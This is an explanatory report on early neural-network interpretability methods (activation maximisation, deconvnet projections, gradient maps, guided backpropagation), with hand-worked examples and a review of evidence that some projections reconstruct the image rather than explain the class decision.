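# Projecting Network Activations Back to the Input and Perturbing the Input, from Images to Code Models

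## What a convolutional network computes and what one might want explained

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, so reading the code doesn't reveal why the network produced a particular output. This report covers two early methods for recovering such reasons. The first takes a number from inside the network and traces it back to the pixels that produced it. The second changes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods that highlight parts of an input into much the same two groups, backpropagation-based and perturbation-based. Researchers first used both methods on networks that classify images, and later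 applied the second to networks that read computer programs.

### From pixels to class probabilities

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, one for each colour. Every unit in the network takes some numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function F:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

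The result h is the unit's activation for that input. A unit in a fully connected layer takes in every number from the layer below, while a unit in a convolutional layer takes in only a small patch. Units at different positions in a convolutional layer share one set of weights, called a filter or kernel. Convolution computes the filter's weighted sum at every position, and the resulting grid of activations is called a feature map. Mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it across the input, but deep-learning software often skips this step. Course notes from the University of Pisa treat the difference as unimportant for learning, because training finds the weights either way.

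Teaching slides from MIT use an image with a single row of ten pixels and a filter with the weights −1, 1, −1. Centre the filter on each pixel in turn, multiply, add, and count anything beyond the edge as zero:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After the filter | 0 −1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After max pooling in pairs | 0 0 0 1 0 |

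The only positive sum is at the seventh pixel, a 1 with a 0 on either side. The three 1s in a row give no positive sum, because each has a neighbour that cancels it. The filter therefore picks out isolated bright pixels.

The table's third row shows the effect of ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Max pooling then divides the feature map into regions and keeps the largest value in each. If the isolated 1 moved one place to the right, the pooled row would stay the same. Pooling is insensitive to such small shifts because it discards the position of the maximum. A program can store that position separately as a switch. The deconvnet, a procedure that runs the layers in reverse, relies on these switches.

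Real networks repeat these steps on a much larger scale. The best-known early example, usually called AlexNet, is the one that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described. Its input is a 224 × 224 colour image, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colours deep, which move across the image four pixels at a time. A unit in that layer therefore needs 363 weights, where a fully connected unit would need 150,528. There are five convolutional layers, three of them followed by max pooling, then three fully connected layers, with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters in all. (Some layers also rescale activations relative to those in neighbouring feature maps, a step that matters little for what follows.)

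The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(C))]

Here s(c) is the score of class c and C is the number of classes, 1,000 in AlexNet. If three classes have scores 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the second score drops to −1 and the others stay the same, the probability of the first class rises to about 0.94. It therefore matters whether an explanation concerns a class's score or its probability, because a change to the image can raise the probability of "dog" merely by removing evidence for "cat".

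### The gradient

The derivative of an output with respect to one number measures how fast the output changes as that number changes slightly. The gradient collects these derivatives for many numbers. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting at the output and reusing the derivatives from each layer to get those of the layer below.

Training uses an error that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The training program computes the gradient of this error with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran this procedure for roughly 90 passes over 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

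To explain an activation, one keeps the weights fixed and continues the same computation down to the pixels. In the ten-pixel example, the activation at the seventh position equals x₇ − x₆ − x₈, so its gradient is 1 for the seventh pixel, −1 for each neighbour and 0 for the remaining seven pixels. At the sixth position, the sum is −2 and ReLU outputs zero. The gradient there is also zero because a slight change to any pixel leaves the output at zero. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show that setting the sixth pixel to 1 and both its neighbours to 0 would activate the unit.

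### The 2012 result and the first attempts to look inside

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers held an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 15.3%, which is the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but a single network alone had an error of only 18.2%.

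The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* attributes this success to a labelled dataset of a million images, graphics processors fast enough to train on it, and a handful of modelling practices such as ReLU. These factors explain why training succeeded, but not what the trained filters compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that removing any of the middle layers lowered top-1 performance by about 2%, which they learned by removing layers and testing the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well", and that without one, the search for better models comes down to trial and error.

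The first layer was the exception, because its filters have the same three colour channels as a photograph, so one can print each filter's weights as a small colour picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues did this for all 96 filters and found stripes and edges at various angles and frequencies, along with coloured blobs. They had split the network across two graphics processors, and in every training run the filters on one processor came out largely insensitive to colour while those on the other came out largely colour-specific. One can't print a second-layer filter in the same way, because its weights cover a 5 × 5 patch of 48 feature maps and there is no natural way to show 48 channels as colours.

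One way to study a unit in a higher layer is to collect the images that activate it most. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) discusses the difficulties of deciding how many images to keep, working out what they have in common, and telling which part of each image activates the unit. Another method adds up the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit, but this ignores the nonlinear functions in between, which may matter a good deal.

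Their own proposal was activation maximisation. Instead of searching a dataset, search all possible inputs x of a fixed size ρ for the one that maximises the activation h of the chosen unit, with the network's parameters θ held fixed:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The procedure starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of a unit's activation, meaning the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, with respect to the pixels. It takes a step along the gradient, rescales the image to the average norm of the training examples, and repeats until the activation stops rising. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image is proportional to the unit's filter, so the method extends to every layer a visualization that was already possible for the first.

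Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that strongly activate individual units in networks trained without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of the pixels. The patterns for some third-layer units trained on digits resembled digits, and each unit's pattern mostly activated that unit and few others. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

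Zeiler and Fergus objected that the search needs careful initialisation and that its result does not show the unit's invariances, meaning which changes to the input leave the activation high. The first objection fits poorly with the nine starts that agreed but well with the failure at 20 × 20, and ImageNet photographs are far larger than that. The second seems to me more serious because it holds even if the search works perfectly. For example, a single ideal picture of a dog's face does not show whether the unit also responds to a tilted face.

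Researchers at Stanford tried to identify a unit's invariances by measuring how its activation curves away from its peak in different directions. Their *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* shows the results beside each unit's ideal input. Zeiler and Fergus replied that invariances in higher layers are too complex for this approximation, which assumes a simple quadratic shape around the peak.

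Researchers kept using activation maximisation despite these objections. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) extended it from networks trained without labels to convolutional classifiers, maximising a class score instead of a hidden unit's activation and penalising large pixel values. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added further penalties because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. The more strongly a penalty favours natural-looking pictures, the more the picture reflects the penalty rather than the unit. Ras and colleagues judge that the method can help people understand training and generalisation but is not well suited to explaining individual predictions.

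### What one might want explained

That last judgement depends on what counts as an explanation, and there are at least three different things a person might be asking.

- What pattern excites a given unit?
- What information about the input does a layer retain?
- What does the network's decision depend on?

The ten-pixel example is small enough to answer all of these questions, and the answers differ. An isolated 1 excites the unit. The layer retains the isolated 1 but not the run of three 1s. Replacing the image with 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, which lacks the run, leaves the row after ReLU unchanged, so later layers produce the same output for both images. A real layer has many filters and loses far less. The decision also depends on the weights in later layers. If the next layer multiplies the pooled value by zero, the unit still responds to isolated 1s and the layer still retains them, but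 they don't affect the output.

Krizhevsky and colleagues took the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer as a summary of each image and looked up the training images with the closest summaries. For dogs and elephants, the matches showed the animals in many different poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the original image. This suggests that the layer retains information about the kind of animal but loses much of the information about its pose. The matches do not show which parts of a particular photograph led to the label "elephant".

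These questions are easy to confuse. Zeiler and Fergus argue that because they trained their network to discriminate between classes, the patterns that excite its units implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative. But knowing what excites a unit doesn't establish what the decision depends on, which requires separate evidence.

The phrase "black box" causes a similar confusion. It can mean that a person can submit inputs and read outputs but has no access to the weights or activations, as when a company sells the use of a model over the internet. It can also mean that nobody understands the network, even when all its weights are available. Hadji and Wildes (2018) use the second sense in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* when they write that many researchers use these networks as a black box with only a vague idea of why they work. Only the first sense limits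 which methods can be used, because activation maximisation and projection back to the pixels need access to the network's internals. Occlusion, which covers part of an image and records the new output, needs only the outputs, so it works on either kind of black box.

### How a program enters a network

Before a network can process a program, its designer must choose how to represent the program as numbers. The simplest choice is to split the code into tokens and give each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. The line `x = read(); if (x > 0) y = x;`, for example, contains tokens such as `if`, `(`, `x` and `>`. Another choice is the syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure. The tree for this line has an assignment followed by an `if` statement, whose branches are the comparison `x > 0` and the assignment `y = x`. A program graph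 keeps the tree and adds other connections, such as data-flow edges, which link the place where a variable receives its value to the places that use it. Here, they would link the first `x` to its two later uses, which are on separate branches of the tree. In all of these forms, the input can't be changed as finely as an image can. One can darken a pixel by 1%, but a token such as `if` can only be removed or replaced whole, and deleting a single bracket can make the program invalid.

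## Projecting a single hidden activation back to pixels

Activation maximisation builds an artificial image for a unit. Often, though, one starts with a real photograph that has produced a high activation in a middle layer, and wants to see which pattern in the photograph is responsible. Zeiler and Fergus looked for that pattern with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which maps the activation back to pixels. Deconvolutional networks began as a way of learning from unlabelled images, but the version for visualization involves no learning and reuses the weights of a trained classifier.

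### The algorithm

To project one activation:

1. Run the image forward through the network. At every max-pooling layer, store the switches.
2. Pick one activation in one layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value at the position that its switch records, with zeros everywhere else in the region.
4. Apply ReLU.
5. Filter with the transposed weights. Where the original filter turns a patch into one number, the transposed filter takes one number, multiplies it by the same weights and spreads the results over the patch, adding them up where patches overlap.
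6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, skipping step 3 where a layer has no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

The projection is not a true inverse. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each region, and the switches can't recover the rest. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the zeros that unpooling puts in their place as compensation for the missing information. A transposed filter generally doesn't invert the original filter either. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in their 2013 preprint that the transposed filters invert the convolution, but changed this to "approximately invert" in the 2014 conference version.

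The ReLU in step 4 keeps negative numbers out of the reconstructed feature maps, because the original feature maps have none. There is no ReLU after the last filtering step, so the final picture can have negative pixel values.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A filter with the weights 1 and −1 slides along an image of five pixels in a row. It subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, so its output is positive wherever the brightness drops from left to right. With no padding at the edges, five pixels give four outputs.

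| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Image | 1 2 0 3 1 |
| After the filter | −1 2 −3 2 |
| After ReLU | 0 2 0 2 |
| After max pooling in pairs | 2 2 |

The largest value of the first pair is at position 2 and that of the second pair at position 4, and the switches record these positions. Now project the first pooled unit:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first pooled unit | 2 0 |
| Unpool with the switch | 0 2 0 0 |
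| Apply ReLU | 0 2 0 0 |
| Filter with the transposed weights | 0 2 −2 0 0 |

The result is the filter multiplied by the activation and placed at the switch. It is not a copy of the input, whose second and third pixels are 2 and 0. Projecting the other pooled unit gives 0 0 0 2 −2, the same pattern two pixels further right, although the input there is 3 and 1. Any two neighbouring pixels would produce this pattern if the left one were larger by 2.

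The image affects the projection only through the size of the activation, which sets the contrast, and the switch, which sets the position. If the input were 3 1 1 3 1, the pooled values would still be 2 and 2, but the first switch would record position 1 and the projection would be 2 −2 0 0 0.

In a deep network, many switches place many filter patterns, which overlap and add up. Zeiler and Fergus observe that the result resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. As in the example, the resemblance arises because the deconvnet places learned patterns at positions that the photograph determined, without copying any of its pixel values.

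Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that a projection covers a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer. In the example, both pooled units are active, but the projection of the first doesn't show the second.

### How the deconvnet differs from the gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman compared the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation, one type of layer at a time. The chosen activation is f, the input to layer n is Xₙ, and the deconvnet's reconstruction of that input is Rₙ.

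- **Convolution.** If K is the filter and K′ its flipped version, the gradient is ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ ⋆ K′, where ⋆ stands for convolution. The deconvnet computes Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ ⋆ K′, which is the same operation.
- **Max pooling.** A small change to the largest value in a region changes the pooled value by the same amount, and a small change to any smaller value has no effect. The gradient therefore goes entirely to the position of the maximum, and this is the position that the switch records.
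- **ReLU.** The gradient is ∂f/∂Xₙ = ∂f/∂Xₙ₊₁ · 1(Xₙ > 0), where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The deconvnet computes Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1(Rₙ₊₁ > 0).

The two procedures agree everywhere except at the ReLU, where the gradient depends on the sign of the forward value and the deconvnet on the sign of the backward signal. (Zeiler and Fergus also leave out the rescaling across neighbouring feature maps on the way down, which a gradient would include.) The ReLU difference has no effect in the five-pixel example, because the only signal that reaches the ReLU is positive and so is the forward value at that position. The gradient of the first pooled unit is 0 1 −1 0 0. The projection is twice that, because the deconvnet starts from the activation, 2, while the gradient starts from 1.

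Zeiler and Fergus accepted the comparison in the conference version of their paper, where they describe their procedure as similar to backpropagating a single strong activation. The deconvnet uses a different rule from the gradient at every ReLU, so its output loses the gradient's exact meaning. The reason they give, in a footnote, is that they also tried the gradient's rule and the pictures were "significantly less clear".

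### Gradient maps

Backpropagation can start from any unit, including the class scores in the last layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses this to produce a picture for a whole classification instead of a single hidden activation. The reasoning starts from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is

S(I) = w · I + b

for an image I. Here the size of each weight in w tells how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ one can approximate its score by a linear function whose weights are the gradient:

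S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A small change to a pixel with a large weight affects the score a lot. Each pixel has three weights, one per colour, and the gradient map shows the largest of their absolute values. Computing a map takes only one backward pass, although Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps from shifted and mirrored crops of each image.

Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity also differs from contribution. In the five-pixel example, the third pixel is 0, so it adds nothing to the filter's sum, yet its gradient is as large as the second pixel's.

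Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the gradient maps at least locate the object. For each image, they took the pixels in the top 5% of the map as probable object and those in the bottom 30% as probable background. They then used the colours of both groups to separate the object from its surroundings, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. This gave a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winning entry, trained on images with boxes already drawn, had an error of 29.9%. Their own entry from the previous year, also trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

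That is a respectable result for a network that was never given an object's position. It shows that sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object, but not that the map covers the whole object. The colour step was added because the map might highlight only the object's most distinctive part.

### Three rules for one function

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a third ReLU rule, guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through only if both the gradient and the deconvnet would. Suppose three units had the values 2, −1 and 3 before ReLU on the forward pass, and the signals −4, 5 and 1 reach them on the way back:

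| Rule | Condition for keeping a signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | forward value is positive | −4, 0, 1 |
| Deconvnet | backward signal is positive | 0, 5, 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0, 0, 1 |

The first unit was active, and the signal −4 means that raising its value would lower the activation under study. Of the three rules, only the gradient keeps this information. The second unit was inactive, so the gradient there is zero. The deconvnet still passes the 5 down, so its image includes the pattern that this unit's filter responds to, even though the filter had no match in the photograph.

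*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) explains the rules by where the deciding information comes from. This information comes from the lower layers and the image for the gradient, from the higher layers for the deconvnet, and from both for guided backpropagation.

Discarding negative signals has a cost, which one more unit in the five-pixel network makes visible. Let the unit compute ReLU(2p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the pooled values. Both are 2, so its activation is 2. To compare the pictures at the same scale, start all three procedures from this activation:

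| Rule | Picture |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 4 −4 −2 2 |
| Deconvnet | 0 4 −4 0 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 4 −4 0 0 |

Raising the fourth pixel from 3 to 4 lowers the unit's activation from 2 to 1, and raising the fifth from 1 to 2 increases it to 3. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation wrongly mark both pixels as irrelevant.

The fifth pixel is the more awkward case because its effect is positive, and the two rules are supposed to preserve positive effects. It raises the unit's activation by reducing p₂, which has a negative effect on the unit. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a general account of such paths. It treats the backward pass as a game between two players in which the turn passes to the opponent at every negative weight, and proves that the gradient is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for each player. The path to the fifth pixel crosses two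 negative weights, so the turn returns to the first player and the effect is positive. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation miss this effect because they drop the signal after the first negative weight.

### Why networks without pooling needed another rule

Springenberg and colleagues had a practical reason for the third rule. Their networks had no pooling layers and instead used convolutions with a stride of two to shrink the feature maps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the best of these networks had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for a slightly smaller version with pooling. A larger network without pooling reached a top-1 error of 41.2% on ImageNet, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with less than a sixth of AlexNet's parameters.

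These networks have no switches, so the deconvnet produces the same picture for a given unit whatever the input image, apart from the picture's contrast. The filters are the same for every image, and the ReLU rule depends only on the signal coming back.

This is an advantage for the lowest layers, because one can see what a unit responds to without choosing a photograph first. Springenberg and colleagues made these pictures for the first three layers and found that the striped edge detectors familiar from the first layer of other networks appeared only in the third. In higher layers the deconvnet produced no sharp or recognisable structure, which they attribute to invariance. A unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, but a unit in a high layer responds to many different images that no single picture can represent, so its projection has to refer to a particular photograph.

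Guided backpropagation uses the forward values at each ReLU to make the projection depend on the input image. The pattern of active units differs from image to image, so it can replace the information from the missing switches.

To compare the three rules fairly, they replaced the strides in their trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which supplied switches. For units in the highest layers, guided backpropagation gave much clearer pictures than the other two rules. It worked equally well without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a copy of AlexNet trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

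Each comparison shows four photographs, and the only measure is how the pictures look. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both compute an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one. Their experiments show that the third rule makes sharper pictures, but they didn't test whether sharper pictures are also more faithful.

Later writers have been more suspicious of this sharpness. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the output of guided backpropagation as "sharper edge-like maps", though it considers gradient-based maps in general useful for quick inspection and debugging because they take only a few backward passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is harsher and repeats an earlier finding that the maps look much the same after random numbers replace the network's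 weights. Guided backpropagation is still used, however. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with the same rule that blocks negative gradients. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, engineers now use attributions to correct and steer models as well as to inspect them, so an error in an attribution can lead to an error in the model.

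In the more recent *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) keep the negative signals and instead soften the ReLU gate set by the forward value. They argue that because a ReLU either passes a signal in full or blocks it on the way back, a tiny change to the image can add or remove a whole piece of the projected picture. They replace the hard gate with a gradual one, for instance Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below the forward value z. For the three units above, the gates become 0.98, 0.16 and 1.00, and the signals −4, 5 and 1 become about −3.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The forward pass doesn't change, so neither do the network's predictions.

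Satkiewicz and colleagues compared four gradient-based procedures with versions that use softened signals, on three networks and five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. The softened versions did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than four photographs judged by eye, but it depends on whether the measures capture those three properties.

### What the pictures showed

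Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a network much like AlexNet. For each randomly selected feature map, they found the nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set, projected each one separately and printed the projections next to the corresponding image patches. They used nine activations instead of one to show what each feature map is invariant to. If the nine projections show a dog's face at different angles, then the activation evidently stays high when the angle changes.

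The patterns grew more complex from layer to layer. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to printed text and to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. Feature maps in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses.

One feature map in the fifth layer best shows what the projections add. Its nine patches seem to have little in common, but the projections show the grass in the background and none of the foreground objects, which a person would naturally compare.

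This is a good argument for projecting activations instead of only collecting the images that cause them, but the evidence behind it is thin. A feature map in the fifth layer has 13 × 13 activations per image, or about 8.5 million across the 50,000 validation photographs. We can infer little from the nine largest about the moderate activations, which are far more common and which later layers also use. Even if a feature map in the fifth layer detects grass, the network may not have relied on grass to classify any of the nine images.

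Zeiler and Fergus also tracked individual feature maps during training by projecting the strongest activation at intervals. The patterns in the lower layers settled within a few passes over the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. They concluded that a network should train until it has fully converged. Qin and colleagues recommend using such pictures to monitor training, since patterns that remain noisy can mean that the network needs more time or is overfitting.

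Comparing networks by their pictures is riskier. Grün and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to four networks, with top-1 errors ranging from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for the much deeper ResNet-101, and found that networks with lower error gave more sharply focused pictures. But they showed results for only two photographs, a wombat and a space shuttle, and the networks differ in filter size and stride. A network whose first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time may well give a coarser projection than one with small filters, regardless of which classifies better.

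### Repairing the first two layers of AlexNet

In the best-known use of the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus looked at pictures of the first two layers of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network and found two faults. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns caused by sampling a fine pattern too sparsely.

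The first layer's stride of four can produce such artefacts. If an image contains stripes that repeat every five pixels, a filter's response to them also repeats every five pixels, but the network computes it only at every fourth pixel. Each sample falls at a slightly different point of the stripe, so the next layer receives what looks like a broad pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. With a stride of two, the samples are close enough together to tell these stripes from broad ones.

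Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. In the new pictures, the first-layer filters were more distinct, fewer of them were "dead" (had no visible pattern), and the second-layer artefacts were gone. On the validation set, the top-5 error fell from 18.1% for their replication of the original network to 16.5% for the new network, now usually called ZFNet, and the top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

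The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two repairs, because the new network differed from the original in other ways. Its second layer also had a stride of two, and its third, fourth and fifth layers had full connections, where Krizhevsky and colleagues had left some out to split the network across two processors. Zeiler and Fergus report no network that differs from the original only in its first layer. Halving the first stride also gives each first-layer feature map about four times as many activations, so the new network retains more detail from the image whether or not aliasing was the problem. Enlarging the new network's three middle layers, which didn't require a visualization, lowered its top-5 error further, to 16.0%.

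The deconvnet also contributed less to the diagnosis than the story suggests. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already printed first-layer filters directly as colour pictures, and the five-pixel example shows that projecting a first-layer unit only gives back its filter. The gap between fine and coarse patterns was therefore visible without any projection. The deconvnet's new contribution was to show the aliasing in the second layer, which was not visible without projection.

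The pictures led Zeiler and Fergus to a network that classifies better, which is enough for a diagnostic tool but not for explaining a decision. The faults they found were in the filters and the stride, which are the same for every photograph, so one can find such faults without knowing why the network labelled any particular photograph as it did. When they covered parts of a picture of a car, they found that the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

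## Whether projected images depend on the network's decision

One way to test whether a projected image explains a classification is to compute it again for a different class and see whether it changes, as a class-sensitive explanation should. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "tabby", the backward pass can start from the score for "tabby" or from the score for any of the other 999 ImageNet classes.

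Nie, Zhang and Patel's *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) compared visualizations for different classes on a trained VGG-16, a deeper successor of AlexNet. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture every time. According to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016) had already shown that some backpropagation methods don't discriminate between neurons. Nie and colleagues' explanation is that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation mostly reconstruct the photograph.

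### Why guided backpropagation returns the photograph

Their argument starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer with ReLU and one fully connected layer, and all its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The score for class k is

f(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. Guided backpropagation keeps a unit only if V is positive and the unit was active. For each patch, it multiplies the filters of the remaining units by their V, adds them up and draws the sum at the patch's position.

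Theorem 1 states that with enough filters the result is approximately the input image, whichever class one picks. The proof goes as follows:

1. With many filters, the sum for a patch is close to the number of filters times the average term.
2. V and w are independent, so the average term is the average of max(0, V) times the average of the filters that the patch activates, counting inactive filters as zero.
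3. The average of max(0, V) is c/√(2π). This number is positive and the same for every class, so the class drops out of the calculation here.
4. A patch y activates only filters with w · y > 0, which are the filters that point to the same side as y. Their components at right angles to y are positive as often as negative and cancel. Their components along y are all positive and add up. The average is c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, which is the patch itself at a different scale.
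5. Drawing every rescaled patch at its own position puts the image back together.

A patch of two pixels, 3 and 1, illustrates step 4. The filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their four opposites. The patch activates the first four, with responses 3, 1, 4 and 2, and none of the opposites. The four active filters add up to (3, 1), which is the patch. The exact match is a coincidence, because a patch of 2 and 1 activates the same four filters and gives the same sum. More filters would make the method more precise.

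Step 5 requires the patches to have about the same norm, which Nie and colleagues present as an idealisation. A photograph with bright and dark areas doesn't meet this requirement, so the reconstruction has the wrong relative brightness in places, but a person would still recognise the cat.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues put the upper bound on the order of a thousand for an error below 0.1. Small filters are therefore part of why the pictures look so good.

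### Noise from the other two rules, until there is pooling

Theorem 2 states that in the same network the gradient map and the deconvnet's picture are both approximately random noise, but for different reasons.

The gradient keeps the sign of V, so half of the active filters count positively and half negatively, and on average they cancel. If the four active filters in the example have V equal to 1, 1, −1 and −1, their sum is (−1, 1), which doesn't resemble the patch. The remaining random fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of filters, whereas the sum in guided backpropagation grows with the number itself. Rescaling the map for display makes the fluctuation fill the picture. Some information about the image remains in the correlations between pixels, but the noise obscures it.

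The scores of a random network depend on random weights, so a gradient that correctly shows what those scores depend on should look random too.

The deconvnet discards negative V, but it also adds the filters of inactive units, which point away from the patch. All eight filters in the example sum to zero.

With max pooling, the deconvnet also recovers the image. After ReLU, every value in a pooling region is zero or positive, so the largest value belongs to an active unit unless the whole region is inactive. A 2 × 2 region would be wholly inactive one time in 16 if its four units were independent and each was inactive half the time. The switch therefore has nearly the same effect as the forward condition in guided backpropagation.

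The recovery is never perfect, no matter how many filters there are, because pooling sometimes selects an inactive unit and often skips active ones. Nie and colleagues suggest this may cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

### From random networks to trained ones

Depth changes little as long as the weights are random. Nie and colleagues show that if the layers are wide, the signal reaching the first layer from above is again approximately normal with mean zero, so the same argument applies to deep networks.

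Trained networks are harder to analyze, and the argument for them is no longer a proof. Trained filters don't point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, for example, so a patch without an edge doesn't activate them and disappears from the projected image. The projection then recovers only part of the input image, and the convolutional layers determine which patches remain.

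The other part is meant to explain why the choice of class still doesn't matter. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and plotted the distribution of each unit's weights. The two distributions were almost the same, so they infer that projecting any unit in the layer gives nearly the same picture. Mixing these pictures in different proportions for different classes would then make no difference.

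That inference is weak. Shuffling a unit's weights leaves their distribution unchanged but connects the unit to different features, so two units with the same weight distribution can respond to different things. For trained networks, the support for the claim comes from the experiments.

### The experiments

Nie and colleagues first checked the theorems on random networks, using a photograph of a tabby cat:

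| Network with random weights | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, convolutional | noise | noise | cat |
| The same with max pooling | noise | cat | cat |
| Three layers, fully connected | noise | noise | noise |
| VGG-16 | noise | cat | cat |

The fully connected network fails because each hidden unit takes the whole photograph as input. The photograph is in effect a single patch of 150,528 numbers, and 4,096 random filters are far too few to recover it. Even with the photograph reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

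The last row is the strongest evidence against trusting a projection just because it looks meaningful. Both methods reproduce the cat in fine detail even when applied to a VGG-16 with random weights, which can't recognise anything.

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and computed the pixel-by-pixel distance between the pictures each method produced for the two classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. The gradient scores high even in the random network, where the classes mean nothing, so a large distance shows only that the picture depends on the chosen output, not that it marks the evidence for a class. If the distance is small, the picture hardly changes between classes and can't be used to tell them apart.

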